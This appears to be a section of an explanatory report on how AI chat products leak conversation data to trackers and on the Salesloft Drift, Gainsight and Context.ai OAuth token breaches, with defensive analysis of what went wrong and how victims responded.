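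It is not publicly known whether the intruder took records about AI companies. The Russian news report *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Cursor among WorkOS's customers, but does not say that the stolen records included theirs. WorkOS's bulletins do not name or count the affected customers. Bot Mutiny reports that at least 3,000 companies use WorkOS's services.

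## Trackers and analytics code in AI chat products

The records stolen from Mixpanel contained no conversations, but some AI companies send parts of their users' conversations to analytics and advertising vendors, often by accident. Their chat pages contain trackers, which are third-party code or requests that report a user's activity to another company. The vendors receive this data without a breach, and a later breach at a vendor could expose whatever it kept.

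### What a tracker reads when a chat opens

Suppose Fernhill starts advertising its assistant on a social network and wants to know which ads bring in customers. The network gives Fernhill an advertising pixel, a short script that reports visits to the network. The name comes from an older method that used an invisible image one pixel wide. Fernhill adds the script to all its pages, including the one where Ruth reads her conversations.

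The next morning, Ruth reopens her conversation about the plumber's tax letter. Her browser loads Fernhill's page and runs the script, which reads the page's address and title. It also reads an identifier that it saved in her browser on an earlier visit, in a small file called a cookie. It then sends the network a request like this invented one:

| Field | Value | What the network can learn |
|---|---|---|
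| Event | Page view, 9:42 | Someone opened the page |
| Page address | Fernhill chat, conversation 7f3a91 | Which conversation it was |
| Page title | Late VAT penalty for Hartley Plumbing | What it was about |
| Cookie identifier | 5820417736 | It is the same browser as last week |
| Hashed email | A string of 64 letters and digits | It is Ruth, if the network has her address |

The request contains no message text, but it includes the page title, which Fernhill's AI wrote as a summary of Ruth's question. The title therefore discloses the plumber's tax penalty to the network. Chat products commonly treat each conversation as a page with its own title, and many trackers collect page titles by default. This is fairly harmless on a shop's website. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page titled "Men's Running Shoes".

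The hashed email is a scrambled version of Ruth's address. The same address always produces the same string, so a network that already has her address can scramble it too and look for a match.

The page address can reveal even more than the title. If only Ruth can open the conversation, the network can use the address only to recognize when two requests concern the same conversation. But suppose she creates a share link for Dunmore's manager, and anyone with the link can open the conversation. If the script also runs on the shared page, it sends that link to the network, which could use it to read the whole conversation.

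Bekos and colleagues tested which user actions caused nine chat sites to send out data. All nine sent a conversation's title to a tracker when the user went back to an earlier chat. Only six sent a title or question as soon as the user submitted a prompt, partly because some trackers ran before the AI had written the title. A company that checks its own site by asking one question could therefore miss the problem. You.com put the user's question in the page address, so every tracker that recorded the address received it word for word.

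### Session replay, apps and server-side forwarding

Session replay tools record a page so staff can later watch how someone used it. They copy the text on the page, which in a chat product includes the questions and answers. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded what the browser sent. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity, a replay tool, the exact question and parts of the answer, along with the user's name and email address, which were visible on the page.

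Microsoft's own Copilot also used Clarity, but the researchers found only message identifiers and message order in its data, with no readable text. A company can set a replay tool to mask text, or keep the tool off chat pages.

Support chat bubbles collect data too. Jazlan and colleagues found that on Claude and Mistral's chatbot, the support chat provider Intercom received the user's name and email address when the page loaded, even if the user never opened the support chat. LeakyLM, a project by researchers at the Madrid institute IMDEA Networks, reported that on Claude, Intercom also received the URL of the current conversation about every two minutes. Intercom needs contact details once someone asks for help, but it has no obvious need for a log of conversations before then.

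Phone apps use SDKs instead of these scripts. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the IMDEA team, covers nine AI services on the web and eight of them as Android apps. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all eight apps contained Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, though that alone reveals little about what the apps sent. Perplexity's app sent Wingify, a testing service, the text that users typed, according to Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*. Claude's app sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection company, according to *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026).

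In server-side forwarding, the user's browser sends data to the AI company's own server, which passes it to outside companies. LeakyLM found that xAI's chatbot Grok sent the conversation's address and title to such a server after three messages, for forwarding to Meta and TikTok. It also found settings for forwarding Claude users' activity to 11 advertising and marketing services. These settings stopped Meta's pixel from receiving conversation titles, which suggests that Anthropic had considered the risk. Outsiders cannot watch traffic between two companies' servers, so the researchers inferred the forwarding from the settings and from what the browser sent.

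A browser blocker mostly works by blocking requests to addresses on a list of known trackers, so it would probably stop Ruth's browser from contacting the social network. It would often miss a tracker that Fernhill ran through its own web address, as Anthropic did with an analytics tool called Segment, and it cannot stop Fernhill's server from sending data. It also doesn't protect the apps on Ruth's phone. Refusing cookies can work where a blocker fails, if the company respects the choice. LeakyLM reports no sign of Claude's forwarding after a user refused non-essential cookies.

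### What the trackers received

Researchers studied add-ons before they studied the main chat sites. OpenAI let users build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, with "Actions" that sent data to outside developers' services. Jazlan and colleagues cite two audits, which found that some Actions collected data OpenAI had prohibited and that only 5.8 percent disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy. Unlike an advertising pixel, though, an Action usually needs some of the user's request to work. In 2025, UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* tested nine AI assistants that run in the browser and found that they often shared personal information with trackers such as Google Analytics.

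The 2026 studies of chat sites report three kinds of finding, which headlines often treat as one: that a tracker was present, that it received data identifying a person, and that it received something from the conversation.

| Study | Products tested | Tracker present | Identifying data sent | Conversation data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | Third parties received data from 17 | Names or emails from several | Message text from 3; links or chat identifiers from 15 |
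| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | 13 tracker domains in an average session on a general-purpose site | Emails from 19 of the 21 that sent titles | Titles from 21; full questions from 9 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 websites, 8 Android apps | All 9 services | Often sent with conversation data | Links, titles, questions or screenshots from 6 websites and 3 apps |

The numbers for conversation data are not comparable, because Oliveira and colleagues count links that only their owner can open, which reveal almost nothing about a conversation, together with full questions. The 21 products that sent titles include Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where the title is only the name of the character the user is talking to. They also include iAsk twice, once as a study tool and once as a companion.

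Websites can publish a list of the outside addresses their pages may contact, but a tracker's presence on the list doesn't establish that it ran. Claude's list had 56 outside domains, but Bekos and colleagues did not find Claude sending titles or questions to trackers in May 2026. Jazlan and colleagues, in a paper from April, had found a word from their question in a page title that Claude sent to Intercom. ChatGPT's list permitted trackers from Facebook and TikTok, among others. LeakyLM reports that none of them ran in its tests and suggests that this might depend on the user's country or type of account. That may well be right, because Bekos and colleagues, testing from the eastern United States, found that Meta was receiving ChatGPT conversation titles.

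The most serious cases are those in which trackers receive both a user's identity and content from their conversations. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Writesonic, a writing assistant, gave email addresses and conversation data to six companies, including Mixpanel. A theft from Mixpanel like the one in 2025 could therefore expose who some Writesonic users were and what they were asking about.

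Bekos and colleagues found that at 15 of the 21 products, a single company received both the email address and part of the conversation. On six of the eight general-purpose sites among these 15, the two arrived in one request or with a shared identifier, so the company could easily connect them. On the other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, it would have had to match them using something less certain, such as the user's network address.

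The researchers told the health and companion chatbots about symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication. Of these products, only iAsk's companion mode leaked, but it sent the question word for word and the email address unscrambled. About 3 percent of the health group's tracker requests contained a title, question or email address, compared with 24 percent for the education group, where SciSpace caused most of the leaks. Each group had so few products that these figures reflect individual companies more than health or education chatbots in general.

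Google received more than 40 percent of the tracker requests from the general-purpose sites, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70 percent. This concentration makes it easier to connect one person's activity on several chatbots, particularly if that person uses the same email address for all of them.

This does not show that anyone at those companies read a conversation. The researchers could see what left a browser or phone, but not what the recipient stored or did with it. LeakyLM acknowledges that it has no evidence of trackers reading chats. In a post titled *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argued that the project had overstated its case, since a leaked link could open a conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity setups. That is a fair point about links, but ndurner treats leaked titles as a narrower data privacy issue, and a title such as "Late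 VAT penalty for Hartley Plumbing" reveals what the plumber would most want to keep private even if the link doesn't open the conversation.

Grok had the worst combination of settings because its conversations were open by default to anyone with the link, and it sent those links to trackers. If a user had accepted all cookies, sharing a chat also sent TikTok's tracker a screenshot and some of the message text. The researchers put test links in Grok conversations, and Cornelißen reports that these received 70 visits from 70 network addresses in 14 countries. The visits are weak evidence that a tracker company was reading the conversations, since they could have come from Grok's own systems. Perplexity, for example, opened links in its users' chats.

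### Consent, replies and fixes

The companies' privacy policies give ordinary reasons for collecting and using data, such as analytics, advertising, debugging and customer support. Advertising has become a stronger reason since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, as IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* notes. But a chatbot without ads can still use advertising trackers. Anthropic, which presents Claude as ad-free, probably uses them to measure its own advertising elsewhere.

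A ChatGPT user sued OpenAI in California for allegedly disclosing her questions to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that users agreed to such disclosures because its terms and privacy policy say it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That may be a good legal defense, but probably few users understood that they were agreeing to this. LeakyLM found that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI used broad terms such as "business partners" and did not clearly tell users that conversations might reach advertising services. The policies of ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some vendors but left out Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations.

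Refusing cookies only partly protects users, and paying for an account doesn't clearly help either. Rijo reports that 80.8 percent of third-party services stayed active after a refusal, but that figure counts services that were present, and many of them may have received nothing sensitive. Cornelißen's figure is more useful because it counts trackers that kept collecting data, which happened at four of the nine services. LeakyLM found that Google Analytics ran on Grok whatever the user chose, and that it received conversation titles from free ChatGPT accounts even after a refusal.

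Private or temporary chats may be safer. Seven of the chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested offered them, and none of the seven sent names, email addresses or conversation data to third parties from a private chat. LeakyLM, however, warns that private mode did not prevent exposure. The findings may differ partly because Jazlan and colleagues started recording only after the private chat had begun, so they missed anything the ordinary page had already sent.

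Several of these findings are now out of date:

- Perplexity removed Meta's pixel on April 3, 2026, three days after a user filed a class action over it.
- ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had found receiving conversation data. News reports in October 2026 were still describing tests from May.
- TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it.

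Six other companies replied to Bekos and colleagues without confirming a fix. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to their staff, while Genspark and ChatOn only acknowledged it. The IMDEA researchers wrote to xAI in April, but it had not answered them. On September 10, Grok's conversation links were still public by default. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August. The IMDEA team also reported its findings to data protection authorities, and the Spanish authority asked for a discussion at the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators meet.

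Removing a tracker doesn't delete what its owner has already received, so it is better never to send it conversation data. Fernhill could give every conversation the same page title and remove the conversation's identifier from the addresses it reports to trackers, as Jazlan and colleagues recommend. It could still list Ruth's conversations by subject in the sidebar, but a tool that records clicks might then record those titles. That happened at Manus, where the analytics tool Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked on.

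## How stolen OAuth tokens opened hundreds of customer databases: Salesloft Drift

An analytics vendor receives only what a page or app sends it. The vendor behind Fernhill's chat bubble can also fetch records from Fernhill's CRM, because it holds an OAuth token for it. Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, held similar tokens for its customers, many of whom kept their records with Salesforce, a large CRM provider. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy contact details and support conversations from those customers, including several well-known security companies.

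### How an app gets a token

Suppose Owen, the Fernhill developer, is setting up the chat agent. He clicks a button in its settings to connect the CRM, which starts the following steps:

1. The chat vendor sends Owen's browser to the CRM's own login page, where he enters his password and a code from his phone. The vendor never sees either of them.
2. The CRM lists what the vendor wants permission to do, such as reading contacts and adding new ones. Owen agrees.
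3. The CRM passes the vendor a one-time code through Owen's browser. The vendor's server swaps it for an access token and a refresh token, using a password of its own, called a client secret, to prove that it is the real vendor.
4. The vendor's server includes the access token in every request it sends to the CRM, whether to look up a customer or to save a conversation.
5. The access token expires, often within a few hours. The vendor's server then presents the refresh token and gets a new access token without involving Owen.

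This is safer than giving the vendor Owen's password, which would let it do anything he can. Fernhill can also disconnect the chat agent without affecting anything else.

But the CRM checks Owen's password and phone code only in step 1. From step 4 on it checks the token, and an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious app bypasses many defenses once an employee has approved it, including multifactor authentication, password resets and login monitoring. The app's activity can also look trustworthy because Salesforce issued the tokens. Someone who steals a token from a legitimate app has the same advantages.

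The token's scope limits what a thief can do with it. If the chat agent's token only allowed it to add new contacts, a thief could fill Fernhill's CRM with junk but not read old support conversations. The thief's access often also depends on which account approved the app, because the app acts on that account's behalf. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that lost data through Drift, advised other companies not to use administrator accounts for vendors.

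Expiry is a weaker limit. A thief with only an access token must use it before it expires, but the Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). A refresh token can stay valid for months. Many systems require the vendor's client secret to use one, but a thief who has broken into the vendor may be able to copy that too.

Revoking a token disables every copy at once but, like cancelling an API key, it works only after someone notices the theft. Salesloft could revoke its customers' OAuth tokens centrally. According to the security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company replaced the client keys it managed for all of them, which invalidated the affected tokens. Some customers had instead connected a service to Drift with an API key, which Salesloft could not cancel. Each of those customers had to log in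 to the other service and cancel the key there.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to the first summary, which Salesloft posted on September 6, 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. The attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. The attacker also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

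According to a later summary, the intrusion began on March 22, and the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, which work in place of a developer's password, to look for secrets. The attacker also copied code and secrets held in environment variables.

After the first summary, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or Drift's cloud account. The later summary suggests that the attacker may have used one of the secrets from the environment variables to get into Drift's AWS account, although Salesloft has not confirmed this in either summary. How the attacker first obtained the GitHub tokens remains unexplained.

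The theft did so much damage because Drift kept its customers' tokens together, as Heroku had done in 2022. Google analyst Tyler McLellan told reporters that a single token stolen from Salesloft let the attacker get the tokens of any organization linked to Drift (CyberScoop, *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Google, Salesforce and Cloudflare all describe the problem as misuse of a connection that customers had approved, so the attacker did not have to break into Salesforce.

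### Ten days of copying

The copying began by August 8 and lasted until at least August 18. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, describes the attacker's method. The attacker first counted the records in four Salesforce tables: accounts (customer companies), opportunities (possible sales), users (the victim's own staff) and cases (mostly support requests). The attacker then exported large amounts of data and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores business data in the cloud. The attacker deleted the export jobs from victims' Salesforce accounts, but this did not affect the event logs, so victims could still look for evidence.

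Cloudflare published the most detailed timeline of any victim. The attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce database on the evening of August 12 and queried the case records the next day. On August 14 the attacker counted accounts, contacts and users, looked at how staff handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. About two days later, the attacker counted the cases again. On August 17 the attacker logged in from a different network address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and tried to delete the export job 24 seconds later.

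Cloudflare interprets the activity on August 14 as hours of careful study by someone trying to avoid detection, but its log fits an automated tool at least as well. The attacker counted the three tables within 20 seconds, sent one query four hours later, and then three more requests in eight seconds that morning. One of those requests closely matches the sample in Google's general advisory, with the same fields in the same order. Google said the attacker had used a Python program to automate the theft at each organization. The pause and the change of address, though, suggest that a person was still deciding when to take the data.

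Besides opening Salesforce databases, the attacker on August 9 used tokens from Drift Email, a feature that connects to a company's mailboxes, to read email in what Google called a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same company. Elastic, a search software company, found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way, but its Salesforce records were unaffected. Nobody had notified Elastic, which checked because it used Drift.

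### Incomplete warnings

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Google says the attacks then stopped. In its first notice that day, Salesloft reported only a "security issue" and, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare saw no reason to connect the notice with its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on August 23, six days after the thief copied its cases. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, also learned of the problem on August 23.

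Salesloft also underestimated how far the theft reached, telling customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On August 28, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google also revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. CyberScoop counted 58 outside tools that Drift could integrate with. Krebs on Security put the number of affected services in the hundreds, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

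The first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which meant approving the app again and giving it new tokens. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to September 5, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. The summary does not detail the attacker's activity after August 20, and Salesloft had reported no sign of continuing malicious activity. But a customer who reconnected promptly may have put a new token into a system that the attacker could still enter. Salesforce removed that risk on August 28 by blocking Drift's connection.

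Salesforce soon disconnected Salesloft's other products, although investigators had found no sign that the attacker had misused them. Drift returned on September 16, with some of its integrations still switched off. By then Salesloft had replaced its customers' OAuth tokens and its own passwords, shortened login sessions on internal systems and improved its logging. Mandiant also helped Salesloft stop using personal access tokens for GitHub.

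### What "over 700" counts

The most widely repeated number comes from Austin Larsen, the Google advisory's first author, who told reporters on August 26 that Google was aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Google did not say that the attacker had copied data from all of them.

Some later accounts dropped the uncertainty. Konthalapally wrote in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the attackers compromised the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organizations. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* more carefully used "targeted", and its count includes the login company Okta, which the attacker tried and failed to steal from. The number of organizations that lost data could therefore be lower than 700. It could also be higher, because Larsen gave the figure two days before Google announced that the theft extended beyond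 Salesforce connections.

Salesforce said at the time that the incident had affected a "small number of customers". This does not necessarily contradict Google, since several hundred companies would be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Salesloft advertises more than 5,000 customers, but not all of them used Drift, so that figure does not show how many were exposed. By the time CyberScoop interviewed Okta and Zscaler, nearly 40 companies had disclosed that the campaign had involved them.

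More than 20 of those companies sold security products. Cory Michal, security chief at the software company AppOmni, thought the large number of security and technology victims suggested that the attacker was preparing to attack those companies' customers. McLellan instead called the campaign "broad and opportunistic", aimed at anyone who had connected Drift to Salesforce. McLellan's explanation seems more likely because the attacker used an automated tool. Security companies may be prominent among the known victims partly because they keep better logs and their customers expect them to disclose breaches.

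### Who did it

Google calls the attacker UNC6395. "UNC" is short for "uncategorized" and marks activity that Google has not assigned to a known group. Cloudflare calls the attacker GRUB1. In early September 2025, Larsen said no compelling evidence connected the thefts to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, or to any other known group.

ShinyHunters first said it had carried out the attack and later denied targeting Salesforce support cases, according to teiss' *Hackers exploit Salesloft integration to steal Salesforce data*. Members of a Telegram channel called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters 4.0 also claimed responsibility, but Larsen told Krebs on Security that they seemed to know only what the press had published.

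In mid-September, the group made a more detailed claim. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) relayed a report that the group said it had stolen that many records from 760 companies. A record is one entry in a table, such as a support case, so the figure is not a count of people affected. The group also shared a list of source code folders from Salesloft's GitHub repository, according to ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records*. The list is better evidence than the Telegram posts, but it could have come from someone else who had the code. ITPro also noted that the group's account of the stolen tables matched Google's analysis, but this adds little evidence because Google had published the names of those tables three weeks earlier.

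The claims are easy to confuse because Salesforce customers were facing a second campaign at the same time. In that campaign, callers posing as IT staff persuaded employees to approve a malicious app, which then received its own valid tokens. The attackers, whom Google calls UNC6040, stole data from one of Google's own Salesforce databases. Some of their victims later received extortion emails signed by ShinyHunters. In its September 12 alert, the FBI listed UNC6040 and UNC6395 separately and described different methods of gaining access. By July 2026, SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) was attributing both campaigns to ShinyHunters and giving a total of up to 700 victims over a year. The attribution may turn out to be right, but the total appears to be Google's estimate for Drift alone.

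### What the victims lost

Cloudflare used Salesforce to manage customer support and Drift to let visitors contact the company through its website. The attacker took the subject lines and text of support cases and customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and countries, but no attached files. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could use to control their Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

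The count of 104 probably misses some of what a thief could use. Cloudflare built its search tools to recognize its own tokens, but customers could also have sent its support staff database passwords or other companies' keys. Cloudflare could not replace those, so it told customers to change any credential they had ever shared with support. The stolen tokens stayed usable for more than a week, until Cloudflare replaced them between August 26 and 29.

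Cloudflare also removed all Salesloft software from its systems and disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce database. It reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now replaces weekly. Cloudflare emphasized that nobody had entered its own infrastructure, much as OpenAI did after the Mixpanel theft. But it also apologized and accepted responsibility for choosing the tool.

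Zscaler, which sells network security, lost business contact details, information about customers' licenses and text from some support cases. In *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident*, its security chief, Curry (2025), described the case material as "header content", but the listed fields include descriptions, resolution notes and "Data Collected", which could hold much of what a customer and an engineer wrote to each other. Zscaler expanded its description of the case data twice in the following week. It revoked Drift's access, replaced other API tokens as a precaution and tightened the checks its support staff make on callers. It reported no misuse but did not publish a count of secrets.

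Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The thief used the token during those weeks. Curry also told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, gave less detail. Its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the stolen data as mostly business contact information, internal sales records and basic case data. The company contacted a "limited number" of customers whose data might be more sensitive. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the more sensitive data could include credentials written into support cases.

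| Company | What the attacker copied | Secrets found | What the company replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Contact details and support-case text | 104 Cloudflare API tokens | Those tokens and the credentials of all services connected to Salesforce |
| Zscaler | Contact details, license information and some support-case text | No count given | Other API tokens |
| Palo Alto Networks | Mostly contact details, sales records and basic case data | No count given | Disconnected Drift, with no replacements mentioned in its statement |
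| Okta | Nothing | None | None reported |

Okta also used Drift, and the attacker had a valid token for its Salesforce database. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that attempts to use it failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the log showed only a short burst of attempts before the attacker gave up.

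Other Drift customers could have set the same restriction, since Salesforce offers it and Drift's traffic came from a known set of addresses. But Bradbury said that setting it up can take days or weeks of testing and requires information from each vendor whose app connects. Okta also had to route its employees through a private network to avoid locking them out. Many other online services do not offer the restriction.

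Okta also recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to the program that requested it. The program signs each request with a private key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. Okta has a commercial interest in recommending DPoP because its products support it, but the method addresses the kind of theft that happened. It would have failed if Drift had stored the private keys where the attacker could copy them too. Restricting tokens to approved IP addresses also fails if a thief sends requests from the vendor's own servers, which the attacker did not try at Okta.

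Some companies had to investigate even though they had not lost data from their own databases. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) reports that the security company's Salesforce systems were unaffected, but that another company's affected system held support-case data about 20 Sophos customers. Workday disconnected Drift and also checked which of its vendors used it.

### Why support cases were worth stealing

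A customer with an urgent technical problem will put whatever might help into the large text box of a support case, even credentials. Most other CRM fields hold names, phone numbers and sales figures, which don't give an attacker access to other systems.

Suppose Fernhill's gateway starts rejecting requests from Owen's program. He opens a support case with the gateway company and pastes in 200 lines of error messages, one of which contains the program's API key. An engineer fixes the problem and closes the case, but the text stays in the gateway company's CRM. If the company has connected Drift to that CRM, a thief with the Drift token can read the key months later, even though Fernhill has never used Drift. By then, Owen may not remember what he pasted.

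Cloudflare says it never asks for credentials in support cases but acknowledges that customers may include keys or logs when troubleshooting. A rule against sharing secrets would help, but customers reading a long log are usually looking for the error and may not notice a secret in it.

The attacker could find keys in the cases without reading them, because software can search for the keys' formats. The identifiers of long-term AWS keys, for example, begin with AKIA, so Google told victims to search their own records for those letters and for words such as "password" and "secret". Victims had to find and cancel the credentials before the attacker, who could search many companies' data at once, used them.

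The thief obtained some working secrets. A Google Cloud spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the stolen data included victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). It is less clear whether anyone used them. On August 26, McLellan said Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations. But Cloudflare found that on August 9 the attacker had tried to check whether a Cloudflare customer's API token still worked, using a program that searches for and tests secrets. The token was no longer valid. Since the attacker had not yet entered Cloudflare's Salesforce database, the token must have come from somewhere else, possibly another Drift customer's records. This suggests the attacker was testing secrets within a day or two of the first known thefts.

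### How far this was an AI incident

Many reports accurately described Drift as an AI agent or AI chatbot, and the security company Trend Micro filed its analysis of the theft under artificial intelligence. The attacker took the tokens from Drift's cloud account, and the published investigations do not mention anyone tricking the chatbot into revealing data or tampering with its model. Most of what victims reported losing was material in their CRM systems, not Drift's chats with website visitors.

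The incident provides little evidence about the security of AI models. An older chatbot that followed a fixed script would have needed a similar token to file its conversations, and the same attack would have worked. Similar thefts have happened at vendors whose main product is not a chatbot, including Gainsight in October 2025 and the market research service Klue in June 2026. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) describes the Klue theft.

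The Drift breach is still relevant to companies that buy AI agents, because agents need standing access to other systems. An agent answering a question about a broken login is more useful if it can read the customer's earlier support cases, so the buyer has a reason to give it a broader token than a contact form would need. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, but it does not explain why Drift's token could read all of Cloudflare's support cases.

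AI agents may also keep working from copied data after a company cuts their access. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's products, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents for researching accounts and writing emails would keep running on records they had already copied from the CRM. Customers could no longer protect those copies by revoking a token. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in that part of Salesloft's systems, so there is no sign that the attacker took them.

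## Later breaches through connected apps: Gainsight and Context.ai

Two later breaches also involved stolen OAuth tokens. In November 2025, hackers said they had used secrets from the Drift theft to break into Gainsight, another vendor connected to many companies' Salesforce databases. In spring 2026, an attacker reached customers of the hosting company Vercel through Context.ai, an AI company. Vercel had never hired Context.ai, but one of its employees had connected Context.ai's tool to a work account.

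### Gainsight's link to Salesforce

Gainsight sells software that helps companies keep their customers. If Fernhill used it, Gainsight would read Dunmore's records from Fernhill's CRM and could add a task there, such as calling Dunmore before its contract ends. Gainsight would therefore need a token that could change records as well as read them.

On November 19, 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about unusual activity through Gainsight's app. Requests were coming from network addresses that Gainsight did not use, according to a Gainsight employee's record of questions and answers, *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS (ARCHIVE)* (Krempges, 2025). Salesforce revoked every token for Gainsight's apps and removed the apps from its marketplace. Each token the attacker used opened only one customer's database, so the attacker must have had a separate token for every victim.

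Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers, then a longer list two days later, but neither company published the new total. Google analyst Austin Larsen said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce databases. ShinyHunters claimed 285, according to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks. But Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of only "a handful of customers" whose data the breach had affected.

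These figures could all be accurate. An attacker can test a token on a database without copying anything, and Google counted databases even where it had not confirmed a theft. Ganapathi counted only the cases Gainsight knew about, and Gainsight depended on Salesforce for that information. The day after the discovery, Salesforce had still not told Gainsight whether anyone had taken data.

ShinyHunters also said that the Drift and Gainsight campaigns had hit almost 1,000 organizations in total, according to *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign involving an application* (2025), a report by the news site DataBreaches. The group had earlier claimed 760 victims from Drift, which would bring the total to 1,045. Either some companies were hit in both campaigns or the group was giving rough numbers.

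The start of the thefts is also uncertain. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, dates the unauthorized access from October 23 to November 19. Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach* gives November 8 as the first activity, based on the list of suspicious addresses and program names that Salesforce had published when the article was written. The security company Reco's version of the list includes activity on October 23, so Salesforce probably added the earlier entries later. Customers need the date to decide how far back to search their logs. On November 21, Gainsight recommended searching the previous four weeks, which would have missed any activity on October 23.

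### The claimed connection with Drift

ShinyHunters said it had broken into Gainsight using secrets from the Drift theft. This is plausible because Gainsight had been a Drift customer. Unit 42 reports that Gainsight acknowledged on September 3 that the Drift attacker had probably obtained business contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. One of those cases could have contained a working key. ShinyHunters also claimed to have had access to Gainsight for nearly three months, which would put the break-in shortly after the Drift thefts.

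Some evidence suggests that the same people carried out both campaigns. Salesforce's logs from each contain requests carrying the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", though someone else could have copied the name. Larsen said the Gainsight attacker was probably ShinyHunters and linked the group to the campaign in which callers posed as IT staff. He did not name UNC6395, Google's label for the Drift attacker, in his remarks to CyberScoop, but he compared the two thefts in a LinkedIn post.

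Even if one group was responsible for both, it could have obtained Gainsight's tokens some other way. Gainsight hired Mandiant to find the cause, but Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) does not give one. The summary reports no evidence of an active attacker in Gainsight's logs. But according to Krempges' later *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (2025), Gainsight had already told customers that its logs would not help them analyze the suspicious activity, so the absence of evidence is limited reassurance.

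Gainsight's fixes are consistent with a theft of keys. It replaced its credentials for Salesforce, Snowflake and Amazon storage, deleted unused keys and added alerts for bulk testing of stolen keys. But a careful company might do all this without knowing how an attacker got in.

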